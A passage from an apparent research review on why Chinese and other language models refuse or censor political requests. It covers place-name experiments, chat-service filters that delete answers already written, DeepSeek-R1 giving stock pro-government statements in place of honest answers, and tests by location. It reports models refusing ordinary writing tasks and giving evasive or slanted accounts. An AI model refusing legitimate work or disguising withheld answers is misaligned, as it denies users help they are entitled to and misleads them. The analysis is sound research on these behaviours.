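All four Chinese models refused more often when the setting was China. DeepSeek refused 90.3% of requests set in China and 11.1% of those set abroad, and Kimi and Qwen showed similarly large gaps. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had the smallest gap because it also refused 61.1% of requests about foreign democracies. Language models coded the answers, but human coders who checked a sample also found a large gap, with refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign settings.

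These results are hard to attribute to limited ability, since a model that can plan a petition in Toulouse can plan one in Xi'an. General caution cannot explain them either, because it should affect both requests. The models refused requests set in invented towns about as often as those set in foreign ones, so they were not simply reacting to the mention of a place.

The test does not rule out any cause that is specific to politics in China. These causes include regulation, censored training data, company caution and concern for users' safety. Safety could be a cause because a model could have learned that organizing in China is dangerous for the people who do it.

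### The same test on American models

American models also refused more often when the setting was China, although the Interim Measures give their developers no direct reason to restrict users elsewhere. They can therefore serve as a placebo group:

Chinese models: 86.1 − 24.0 = 62.1 points.

American models: 22.9 − 0.0 = 22.9 points.

Difference: 62.1 − 22.9 = about 39 points.

The American models, which the rule does not bind, thus show a gap more than a third as large as the one in the Chinese models. The remaining 39 points are an estimate of what is distinctive about the Chinese models, which is not necessarily the effect of the rule. The subtraction also assumes that whatever made the American models cautious about China affected the Chinese ones equally. If the cause was censored Chinese text, the Chinese models probably learned from more of it, and 39 points would overstate the part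 that training data cannot explain. But Doubao refused 98.6% of requests about China and had almost no room to refuse more, which would make the estimate too low.

The average also combines very different refusal rates for organizing and writing. The published percentages imply that the American models refused 67 political requests in total, at least 64 of them for help organizing people in China. That is about 44% of the 144 organizing requests set there. The models refused at most two of the 144 requests for help writing an opinion piece about China.

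Chinese models refused both organizing and writing requests. They refused 248 of the 288 requests about China (86.1%), only 144 of which involved organizing. Even if they refused all of those, they must also have refused at least 104 of the 144 writing requests, or 72%. Models from both countries are cautious about organizing in an authoritarian country, but almost only Chinese models refuse to help one person write an opinion piece about China. This contrast is better evidence of a distinctively Chinese restriction than the 39-point average.

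American models are similarly cautious about other countries. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked eight American models and two from DeepSeek for protest flyers and satirical limericks about political leaders and institutions. It sent the requests from Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five places that enforce laws against political criticism, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, compared with 14% for five that do not.

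Chinese AI rules cannot explain why an American model would refuse to criticize the king of Thailand. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticizing the Thai king and all five for one criticizing Xi Jinping, but wrote all five criticizing Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer requested, while Gemini 3 Pro, from the same company as Gemini 3 Flash, refused three of the five about Xi.

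This variation suggests that how a company trains each model matters a great deal, even without a legal duty. The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. It also warns that models' explanations of their own behavior, such as Gemini 3 Pro's references to laws against insulting the monarchy, are unreliable.

### Organizing and criticism

Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors often left criticism of the government alone but removed posts that could bring people together. Liu and colleagues built on this research by testing whether models follow the same distinction. Averaged over all three settings, Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests for help with organizing and 32.6% of requests for help with writing, a difference of 27 percentage points. They refused requests that opposed the government only 15 percentage points more often than requests that supported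 it.

Even when the user supported the government, Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organize support for a policy, compared with 23.6% of requests to write in support of it. American models also refused organizing requests more often than writing requests, but mostly when the user opposed the government. The main difference between the two groups was in how they treated supporters, for whom the refusal rate rose by about 7 points in American models and 30 points in Chinese models when the request was to organize. For opponents, it rose by about 22 and 24 points.

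This pattern looks more like a concern with social stability, which the Interim Measures address, than loyalty to the government. It also resembles Chinese social media censorship from a decade before the Measures. Older censorship practice and the new rule would lead to nearly the same result, so the finding doesn't show which one explains it.

The result is less certain than the effect of the Chinese setting. DeepSeek was slightly less likely to refuse organizing requests than writing requests, so the average increase comes from the other three models. Liu and colleagues also tested harmless activities, such as a charity book drive, and found that asking for help with organizing rather than writing raised Chinese models' refusals by 8 points. Subtracting this leaves about 19 points for politics. The p-value for this difference is 0.037 allowing for variation between topics but 0.26 allowing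 for variation between the four models, so it is unclear whether other Chinese models would show the same pattern.

Chinese models refused more of the writing requests than China's technical standard calls for. Under the standard, providers should refuse obviously extreme questions and answer the rest. An opinion piece that uses official statistics to support a government policy is not extreme, yet the published totals imply that Chinese models refused at least 44% of requests for such pieces about China. The models probably understood the requests they refused. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, the three models that completed the task recognized 95% of the low-risk ones as not involving mobilization.

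This pattern might arise if a company fears punishment for a bad answer more than for an unnecessary refusal. Pan and Xu describe another apparent case, in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. They suggest it may have refused because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao. If regulation caused these refusals, it probably did so through the threat of enforcement rather than the text of the standard.

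### Why the aggregate comparison is weak

Liu and colleagues' comparison of whole groups of models gives much less support to a Chinese pattern. Its 18.4-point result for political requests, compared with other harmful ones, is compatible with chance (p = 0.243). The choice of requests probably made a clear result harder to find. The political requests were for help with things like rigging an election, planning a coup or persecuting an ethnic group. Responsible developers everywhere have reasons to block such requests, which makes them a poor test of a Chinese content rule. The Chinese models also refused 100% of the nonpolitical requests, so their refusal rate on those could not go higher. Gemini refused only 20.7% of the political requests, which accounts for much of the difference between the groups.

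The weak aggregate result is consistent with the place-name experiment because the two tests measure different things. Chinese models may be no more reluctant than American ones to help a would-be dictator, but much more reluctant to help a citizen in Chengdu.

### Fewer refusals and more deflection in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese-developed models. The effect of organizing was almost the same, at about 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries was about 18 points instead of 62.

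This is partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese. There, 23% of answers to political prompts redirected the user to official channels, gave heavily qualified help or otherwise avoided the task without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. When Liu and colleagues counted these answers as failures to help, the gap in Chinese grew from 18 to 32 points, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed nearly half of it. The coding of the Chinese answers is preliminary, and these figures may change.

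Even 32 points is only about half the gap in English. The gap could be smaller in Chinese because the models refused fewer requests about China, or because they refused more requests about foreign politics. For instance, a Chinese-language request might suggest that the user is in China, which could make a model more likely to refuse requests about any political activity.

### The case for training data

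*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes the strongest case that a government can affect models without regulating them. The researchers found that about 3.1 million documents (1.64%) in the Chinese portion of CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, overlapped heavily with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

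Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material. Commercial models also appear to have learned from this material. When Waight and colleagues gave GPT and Claude models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly.

Waight and colleagues then showed experimentally that state-scripted text can change a model's answers. They gave Llama 2, an American model trained on little Chinese text, additional training on different sets of Chinese documents. After only 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model's answers about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered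 that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy.

This experiment provides stronger causal evidence than anything available for regulation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause themselves and kept the starting model the same. It shows how training on state media can change a small model, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

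The behavior of commercial models fits this account. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance. A further test covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. For countries with less press freedom, models tended to give more favorable answers in the local language than in English.

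None of these models came from a Chinese developer, so Waight and colleagues show that the Chinese state can influence models whose developers it does not regulate. The same influence could explain some of the political slant in Chinese models, and possibly some of the caution that Liu and colleagues found in American ones.

The evidence does much less to explain refusals. Waight and colleagues measured how favorable the answers were, and the retrained Llama model still answered the question about autocracy. State media contains a great deal of praise for the government, but training on praise is unlikely to teach a model to apologize and decline. Censorship can also leave gaps in what a model knows, which might make it refuse questions about obscure dissidents, but such gaps cannot explain why a model refuses to write an opinion piece on pensions in Chengdu when it will write one about Paris.

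The language results are also hard to explain if Chinese text was the main cause of the refusals. The effect should then be strongest in Chinese, as it was in Waight and colleagues' experiments. But Pan and Xu found only a modest difference between languages, and Liu and colleagues found that the gap between China and foreign countries was much larger in English. Developers may have taught the models to refuse in ways that hide the effect of the data, but then the data would not be the direct cause of the refusals.

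Some refusals contain wording that the developer must have taught the model in later training. In an example from Noels and colleagues, DeepSeek declined to discuss Liu Xiaobo and described itself as "an AI assistant created by DeepSeek to be helpful and harmless". But the company may have taught the model to refuse dangerous requests in general, and censored text may have led it to treat Liu as dangerous.

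Researchers could test the training-data explanation directly by training one copy of a model further on censored Chinese text and another on uncensored Chinese text. They would then teach both copies to refuse the same harmful requests and send them Liu and colleagues' prompts. If only the copy trained on censored text refused to help in China, the explanation would be much stronger.

### Russian and other models

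If Chinese AI rules were the only reason models avoid domestic politics, models from other countries would not do so. Noels and colleagues provide a partial test, using about 156,000 answers from 14 American, Chinese, Russian, French and Israeli models to the request "Tell me about" followed by a political figure's name. They asked in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported.

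Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and both had very high refusal rates in Russian. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China. The Interim Measures do not bind Russian companies, so a model can avoid its own country's politics without being subject to those rules. Russian speech laws, pressure on companies and Russian training data are possible causes, and the study cannot separate them.

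Many models did not show a pattern of avoiding domestic politics, but Gemini refused requests about American figures even though the United States has no rule comparable to China's. The pattern appears under different legal systems, so it is weak evidence that any particular law caused it.

Baidu's chatbot, which the study calls Wenxiaoyan, seemed to be an exception among Chinese models because it did not refuse more often when asked about Chinese figures. But it often left out facts about them that most other models included. These omissions may be another form of withholding, but the evidence is limited. On accusations of serious crimes, for example, enough models agreed on what to mention for only 9 of the 57 Chinese figures. The models that set this standard were mostly Western, so the measure could count an ordinary difference in emphasis as an omission.

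Overall, 3.3% of the answers were refusals, far below the rates Pan and Xu found for Chinese models. Most of the people on the list used by Noels and colleagues are not sensitive in China, whereas Pan and Xu chose subjects the government was known to suppress. Neither result measures how often a Chinese model refuses political questions in general.

### Successive versions of the same model

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) allows a small comparison between versions of one model over time, which removes many of the differences between companies. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in Chinese and English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and sovereignty without being evasive or using the Chinese government's standard phrases.

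Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 passed three questions in Chinese and two in English, while the newer Qwen3 Max passed none in either language. This is weak evidence that Alibaba tightened its restrictions, because the Chinese results differ on only three questions out of ten. Even with all three changing in the same direction, the p-value is 0.25. The two models may also differ greatly in size, and Ko tested both in February 2026, so the results compare two products rather than behavior before and after a rule.

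Ko's scoring measures agreement with a position as well as withholding. A model that repeats the Chinese government's claim to Taiwan fails, even though it has answered the question. Such an answer is relevant to a rule that prohibits separatist content, because a company can comply by having its model state the official position, but it should not count as a refusal.

DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, while Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English. Ko argues that this gap suggests an intention to spread official views to foreign readers, but the study did not test intentions. A simpler possibility is that the models drew on Taiwanese text, because Ko wrote the Chinese questions in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan. Earlier research cited by Noels and colleagues found that Western models avoided topics banned in China when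 researchers used Simplified characters but not when they used Traditional ones.

Several of these studies include DeepSeek models, but their refusal rates come from different questions, languages and definitions of refusal. Any trend over time across the studies could therefore come from differences in the tests rather than changes in the models.

### Regulation, training data or market demand

Market demand is the least developed of the three explanations. Pan and Xu suggest that Chinese users may have different expectations, such as less concern about privacy. A company whose customers want a coding assistant might put little effort into its model's political knowledge, which would lead to short or inaccurate answers. Market demand does not as easily explain why the company would teach its model to refuse requests about Xi'an that it accepts about Toulouse.

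The argument is more plausible for business customers. A bank or school in China may want a model that will never embarrass it politically, so a developer could sell more by making its model stricter. But much of that demand exists because Chinese law makes political content risky for the customer too, so the demand is not fully separate from the law as a cause.

Training data explains favorable descriptions of the government, missing facts and perhaps some refusals about little-known people. Deliberate restriction by developers better fits the refusals of ordinary writing tasks, and it also fits the models' sensitivity to organizing and the large differences between models from the same country. Regulation is the most obvious reason for Chinese developers to impose such restrictions, especially since officials have reportedly audited how models answer political questions.

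Even so, the evidence is only grade 2. Refusals match the content of the rule, but nobody has shown that they increased when the rule was introduced. The most serious remaining alternative explanation is China's earlier censorship system, which made internet companies responsible for political content long before 2023.

Company records could help separate the effects of the Measures from those of the older censorship laws. For example, a developer's training files might sort sample refusals by the 31 risks in the 2024 technical standard, or show that engineers retrained a model after it failed the 95% refusal test. Web data, customer demand and the older laws would not produce those categories or that threshold.

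## Locating the restriction in the system and testing it from several countries

A Chinese developer can restrict political answers through a service filter, the model's weights, or both, and the choice determines which users the restriction affects. The provider can turn a filter on in one country and off in another, but a restriction in the weights is present in every copy of the model.

Knowing which layer restricts an answer also helps identify the cause. Censored training data can make a model less likely to discuss a subject, but it cannot create a separate program that deletes the model's answers. Most studies of political refusals record only the final reply, which doesn't show which layer produced it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiments, although they found a gap between Chinese and foreign settings in open-weight models too.

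### Filters in five Chinese chat services

Ablove and colleagues tested the web versions of five services from March 9 to 16, 2025. They sent each service 240 queries, counting each language version of a query separately. They sent each query five times, using a new chat each time. The table shows how many queries each service's filters blocked at least once.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
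|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

If a query counts as blocked after a single block, the filters look stricter than they would to someone who asks once. Baidu-Chat blocked 78% of the queries at least once but only 504 of the 1,200 individual requests, or 42%. For DeepSeek the figures are 37% and 19%.

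Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many queries as Doubao under the same national rules, so the rules alone don't determine how much a company filters. The table leaves out refusals that the model itself wrote, so Doubao's low total doesn't show that it answers freely. A study that measured only filters would rank Doubao as the most open of the five services, even though a later version of it refused nearly all of Liu and colleagues' political requests about China.

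Some filters check the user's question before it reaches the model. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at this stage, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both simplified and traditional Chinese.

Filters that check the answer were inconsistent. The services blocked 349 queries at this stage in at least one run, but only 29 of them in all five, probably because the model words its answer differently each time and only some versions contain something the filter catches. DeepSeek consistently blocked its answers to "Who is the leader of China?" because almost any answer names Xi Jinping.

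A single run is therefore enough to detect most input blocks but not most output blocks. If a researcher sent each query once before a new rule and once after, many output blocks would appear or disappear by chance.

Web search also complicates the measurement. Ablove and colleagues left search on for every service, and each service controlled when it ran. DeepSeek gave an unblocked answer 22% of the time after completing a search and 88% of the time without one. Search may not have caused the difference, since DeepSeek may search more often when a question is sensitive. But comparing the hosted service with a downloaded copy that has no search changes both the hosting and the access to search.

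### Answers that the service wrote and then removed

A chat service sends its answer in small pieces as the model generates it, and the browser adds each piece to the page. Ablove and colleagues decrypted this traffic on their own computers and compared the text that arrived with the text that stayed on the screen. When DeepSeek finishes an ordinary answer, the last message contains a marker showing that the model has stopped. In a blocked answer, a content-filter marker arrives instead, and the page replaces the text with an error notice.

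In one case, the researchers' computer received Qwen's full answer to the question about China's leader. The answer named Xi Jinping and mentioned his position in the Communist Party, but the screen showed only a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. Answers that DeepSeek and Qwen removed were on average almost as long as their complete answers, while Kimi usually cut its answers off earlier.

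A removed answer is stronger evidence of deliberate restriction than a refusal. Missing knowledge, censored training data or general caution could lead a model to refuse, but none can explain the removal of an answer the model had already written. Someone at the company had to decide what text to remove and build a program to check for it.

The models' inconsistency also suggests why companies use filters. When a model declined a question in its own words, it did so in only about three of the five runs on average. In one run, Qwen described the removal of Qin Gang, China's former foreign minister, as a normal rotation of officials, but in the other four it reported that he had been dismissed and mentioned an alleged affair. A company that could face penalties for prohibited content has good reason not to rely on training to prevent it.

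Even when a restriction is deliberate, the Interim Measures may not have caused it. Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance had spent years building keyword filters and review systems for older products, and could have attached these to chatbots without any new rule. The filters also block more than the 2024 technical standard requires, since it is hard to call a question about who leads China "obviously extreme".

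Qwen's traffic shows that the service attached topic labels to questions it did not block. One label was "Core Socialist Values", a phrase that also appears in the Measures. This seems to link the label to the Measures, but it may only be an automatic description of the conversation. A dated copy of the filter's word list would be much better evidence, because it would show whether the company added terms when the rule was introduced.

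### Whether the filters reach foreign users

Ablove and colleagues, who work at American universities, ran their main tests on their institution's network, so the results show that these filters affect people outside China. They also tested all five services on public Wi-Fi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan from February 19 to 24, 2025, and saw no variation in how the services implemented blocking. For DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, each service's input filter blocked the same questions in all three places. Baidu-Chat also stopped the same 14 queries before the search step in each place.

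The Interim Measures do not require this, because they cover only services offered to the mainland public. The companies may find one filter cheaper to run than two. They could filter mainland and international users differently. Earlier research that Ablove and colleagues cite found that the messaging app WeChat applied one censorship policy in China and another internationally.

Ablove and colleagues report no location tests from mainland China, where users could face the same filters or much stricter ones. The tests they do report changed the network but not necessarily the account. Many Chinese services require a phone number to register, and some accept only mainland numbers, which are linked to identity cards. If a company based its filtering on that number, moving a laptop from Singapore to Taipei would not affect the results.

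If mainland users do get the same filters, the law may have changed the comparison group too, so the uniform results from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan cannot show how large its effect is. They are still good evidence that the law affects users outside the mainland.

### The same model through different routes

Filters can also differ between access routes. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) contains an accidental but almost ideal comparison. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the study's questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but the same model answered all 20 when the researchers sent them through another company's gateway.

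The weights are very unlikely to explain this difference, so the block must have come from something on Moonshot's direct route. Eight of the rejected questions concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi, and six concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. A researcher who switched from a developer's API to a gateway between two rounds of testing could easily mistake the change in results for the effect of a new policy.

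A model's answers can also be restricted by both a filter and its weights. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on claims critical of China and on benign claims. Kimi K3 complied with the critical claims 64 percentage points less often than with the benign ones. Moonshot's API filter blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts, which can account for at most 27.5 of those points. The rest of the gap must have come from how the model answered the prompts that got through.

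DeepSeek's API seems to have had a lighter filter than its chat page. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked the API in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics covered in censored articles. It returned a risk error for four topics and an empty reply for eight, less than 2% in total. Ablove and colleagues used different topics, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

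Qiu and his colleagues also read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before its answer. For 72 topics, the reasoning used key terms from the prompt but the answer contained none of them. This did not happen with any of 20 topics unrelated to China. This kind of omission is harder to trace to one layer of the system than an error message is, because either the weights or a hidden step between the reasoning and the answer could have caused it.

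### Restrictions in the weights

The clearest way to show that a restriction is in the weights is to run the model without the developer's service. *R1dacted* did this with DeepSeek-R1, using 30 questions on each of 96 subjects drawn from material censored in China. R1 withheld a proper answer to every question on 66 subjects, and to more than 90% of the questions on 86. Even on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least restricted subjects, it withheld a proper answer to two-thirds of the questions.

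A keyword search for refusals would catch very few of these replies. The researchers separately collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 restricted and other models did not. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them. It answered the other 97.3% with a standard statement favorable to the Chinese government. For example, when asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it said that Taiwan had always been part of China.

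R1 left its reasoning blank in both kinds of reply. A model is unlikely to learn from censored web pages to skip its reasoning whenever a sensitive subject comes up, so the pattern seems to come from later training on prepared replies. The restriction also depended on the task, as the researchers saw no sign of it when they asked R1 to summarize or translate 1,965 articles that had been censored in China.

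They then sent the 10,030 prompts to other models:

| Model | Connection to R1 | Prompts restricted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | | 100%, because the researchers selected prompts that R1 restricted |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek's general model, which contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models | Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B | None; a reasoning model from Alibaba | 0.13%, counting clear refusals only |

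The prompt selection exaggerates R1's lead over the other models, since prompts chosen for V3 would have made V3 look stricter. But the prompts cover many of the most sensitive subjects in Chinese politics, so the very low rates in the last two rows still show that China's content rules do not produce the same restriction in the weights of all Chinese models.

QwQ is another case where testing only one layer can be misleading. The model refused 13 of the 10,030 prompts when the researchers ran it themselves, but they found it significantly stricter on its official website. They do not report a refusal rate for the website, so the size of the gap is unknown. Most of QwQ's restriction appears to come from the service, whereas much of R1's is in the weights.

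The six smaller models were made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. Distillation can transfer restrictions, even though these models had low rates. The researchers tested this by adding R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. With 30 such answers in the set, the model withheld 191 of 200 answers to new questions about Taiwan and became more restrictive on other sensitive subjects. DeepSeek's own distilled models probably had low rates because their training examples contained few political answers.

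Two reports seem to conflict on whether developers can remove the restrictions in Chinese models. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance. The difference in method may help explain these results, since a developer who adapts a Chinese model directly starts with all of its trained behavior, while one who distills it can choose which answers to copy.

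Restrictions in the weights can also affect foreign users unevenly, depending on the language they use. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, but very few in Spanish or Arabic. *R1dacted*, which measured withheld answers rather than agreement, found a similar pattern in the models it tested. R1 restricted almost all of the 10,030 prompts after translation into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Some of that drop is expected, because the researchers selected the prompts for R1's behavior in English.

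### DeepSeek on its own servers and elsewhere

Lipphardt and colleagues compared the two layers by querying DeepSeek V3 through the company's API and running the downloadable weights on their own servers. Their abstract reports that soft moderation, such as evasive answers, was 15.2% higher in relative terms when they ran the model locally. But their detailed results show more soft moderation through the API (26.8%) than locally (23.2%), and an appendix also gives a higher figure for the API, 26.3%. The abstract's claim, which the conclusion repeats, is probably a mistake.

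The corrected result fits the other evidence of extra filtering in hosted services, but a difference of 3.6 points is small, especially given how much the classifiers disagreed about what counts as soft moderation. Complete refusals were instead slightly more common locally (4%) than through the API (3.5%). Different default settings in the two systems could explain gaps of this size.

The results for statements about religion in China are more suggestive. DeepSeek moderated 41.4% of its answers when used through the API and about 24% when run locally. Different general settings would not obviously produce such a large gap on a subject that Chinese censors care about. To confirm that the service was responsible, the researchers would need to repeat the test with matched settings and compare the gap with the one for religion in other countries.

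### Testing from twelve countries

The same study of 700,000 answers is the largest test of whether a user's location changes a model's answers. Lipphardt and colleagues queried eight hosted models through VPNs, which make a request appear to come from another country. They sent statements in 13 languages from each of 12 countries.

A language model receives only text, so it has no access to a user's network address unless the service passes it on. Any real effect of location must therefore come from the service, for example through a regional filter, a different version of the model or a system prompt that mentions the country. When the researchers put a location in the prompt of Qwen 2.5, a model they ran themselves, they found no significant change in moderation.

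The study's most striking example is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which moderated just over 50% of answers to statements about German politics when the requests came from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. The rate from India was 74% higher than the rate from Brazil. The reported probability of a gap this large arising by chance is below 0.0001.

That probability is much too low, because the test appears to treat every answer as independent. To limit costs, the researchers used only 20 statements about German politics in each round, so the hundreds of answers from each country were responses to those 20 statements in different languages. Ten statements were the same in every location. The researchers chose the other ten at random, and their description suggests that they drew a new set for each location.

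The random draw of statements could produce a large gap by itself. If Gemini treated the ten shared statements identically in India and Brazil, the other ten would have to differ by about 42 points to create a 21-point gap overall, which means about four more moderated statements in the Indian set. If Gemini either always or never moderated a given statement, two random sets would differ by that much a few times in a hundred. The study covered 44 combinations of country and subject, and Gemini was available from nine vantage points, which form 36 pairs. That makes 1,584 possible comparisons for this one model, so a few gaps of this size would be unsurprising.

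This is an extreme case, and chance probably played a smaller role. Anyone could check this in the archived answers by comparing only the ten statements that every location received. If the gap remained, it would be much better evidence that location has an effect.

### Other explanations for the differences

Lipphardt and colleagues sent each query once, and they acknowledge that repeating it would have reduced the variability. With at least 240 answers from each country, randomness in individual answers would usually move the gap by no more than about 9 points, which is too little to explain the Gemini result. Single runs are a bigger problem for smaller differences and for claims about individual statements.

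VPNs are a more serious concern. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026) compared websites loaded through VPNs with the same sites loaded on physical machines in each country. The median number of network requests per site was almost identical in the United States, at 217 and 214, but in India it was 375 through the VPN and 120 on a local machine. A VPN address in India may therefore be a poor substitute for an ordinary Indian connection.

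The brand of VPN also matters. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found that in Chile, two VPN companies sent traffic to very different sets of countries, while another pair gave nearly the same results. Both studies examined websites and network infrastructure rather than chatbots, so they don't show that a VPN changes a model's answers. Lipphardt and colleagues used one company, ProtonVPN, for India, Brazil and Germany, so brand cannot explain the Gemini example. They used other companies for China, Cuba and Iran, so differences involving those three countries are harder to interpret.

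An API request also contains a key that identifies the customer's account. The study describes changing the network address but not the account. If Google bases moderation on where the customer registered, the test would miss the effect.

Russia had the highest overall moderation rate, at 33.0% compared with an average of 29.8%. Unequal availability probably explains much of this difference. Only three of the eight hosted models worked from Russia: DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude had the highest moderation rate of any model in the study, at 38.4%, while GPT-4.1, which had the lowest, was unavailable in Russia.

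If each model behaved the same way everywhere, an overall rate of 29.8% would require the seven models other than Claude to average about 28.6%. In Russia, Claude would make up a third of the sample instead of an eighth, which would raise the average to about 32%. That increase would account for roughly two-thirds of the gap. Only DeepSeek was available from Cuba and Iran, so their averages describe one model. A fair comparison would use only models that worked in every country being compared.

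The differences also do not match the content of any obvious law. If German law made Gemini cautious about German politics, the rate should have been highest from Germany, and Indian law gives Google little reason to restrict the subject. Russian speech laws should have increased moderation of political statements, but moderation of politics from Russia was 15% below average. Chinese rules are distinctive for their treatment of political content, but the most unusual result from China was for hate speech, which models moderated 54.5% more than average. Only DeepSeek and two Gemini models were available there, so that result may reflect the choice of models.

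The location results are therefore grade 1 at best on the graded scale. They show that rates differed between locations, but not that the differences match a rule. Systems may still filter by region to comply with local law. Researchers could detect such filtering more easily by choosing a specific prohibition, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial, and testing whether only the requests it covers get different answers when sent from Germany.

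### How language can pass for location

As an example of large geographic differences, the study's abstract compares soft moderation in "German contexts" (14.3%) with "Zulu contexts" (24.9%). These figures are averages for the two languages across all locations, so they don't show whether people in Berlin and Durban would get different answers to the same text. The researchers sent text in every language from every country, so language cannot explain the differences they found between locations.

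*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) shows how strongly language alone can shift an answer toward a particular country. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, about matters such as unemployment insurance and legal protections against discrimination. They gave each prompt to seven American and Chinese models in English and Chinese, under three system prompts. They then coded by hand which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers assumed.

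When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the answers in English assumed American rules and 53.3% of those in Chinese assumed Chinese rules. With no added system prompt, the models more often compared several countries or stayed general, but the difference between languages was in the same direction. American models assumed Chinese rules in 42.9% of their answers in Chinese and 0.4% of those in English. This difference between languages appeared in all seven models under all three conditions.

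Wang and Suresh describe this as an association rather than a pure effect of language, because translation can change the wording of a prompt and a provider might adapt its service to the user's region without saying so. They ran three of the models on their own machines, where no provider could adapt the service. One of these, Qwen3.5-9B, assumed Chinese rules in 3% of its answers in English and 68% of those in Chinese, a difference that the user's location could not have caused.

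A researcher who changes a prompt's language and location together could easily mistake an effect of language for regional regulation. Suppose the researcher asks about free-expression protections in Chinese from Shanghai and in English from Chicago, and the first answer describes Chinese law while the second describes American law. The provider may seem to have adapted its model to each country, but the model might also have described Chinese law to someone asking in Chinese from Chicago.

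Some studies deliberately use language as a substitute for location. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) simulated location in its chatbot tests for the 2024 European Parliament election by prompting in each country's main language. This is a reasonable way to study what Polish or Portuguese speakers are likely to see, but it cannot show whether a model treats Poland and Portugal differently, because any difference between the countries could equally be due to language.

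To separate the effects of language and location, a researcher has to vary language, network address and account country independently, and keep any place named in the prompt the same. For Chinese services, the most useful missing test would be to send identical questions in simplified Chinese simultaneously from a mainland connection and a foreign one, using both mainland and foreign accounts on each. Running the same weights locally would then show how much of the restriction remains without the hosted service.

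## Models and features delayed or withheld in the EU

Researchers can detect late and missing releases by comparing release dates, without collecting any model answers. Finding the cause is much harder, because companies make these decisions internally and often have an interest in how the public explains them.

Companies have blamed three EU laws for delayed or withheld releases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how companies may use information about identifiable people, including to train models. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that requires the largest platforms ("gatekeepers") to give rivals access on equal terms. The AI Act regulates AI models and systems directly. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta cited the GDPR, Apple cited the DMA and OpenAI cited the AI Act.

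### How often releases reach Europe late

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) compared the dates on which Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released language models in the US, the EU and the UK from June 2018 to May 2026. Of the 375 releases, 11% (about 41) reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and 7% (about 26) reached the UK later or not at all. These counts add up to roughly the study's total of 68 cases, so the total seems to count a model twice if its developer delayed or withheld it in both markets.

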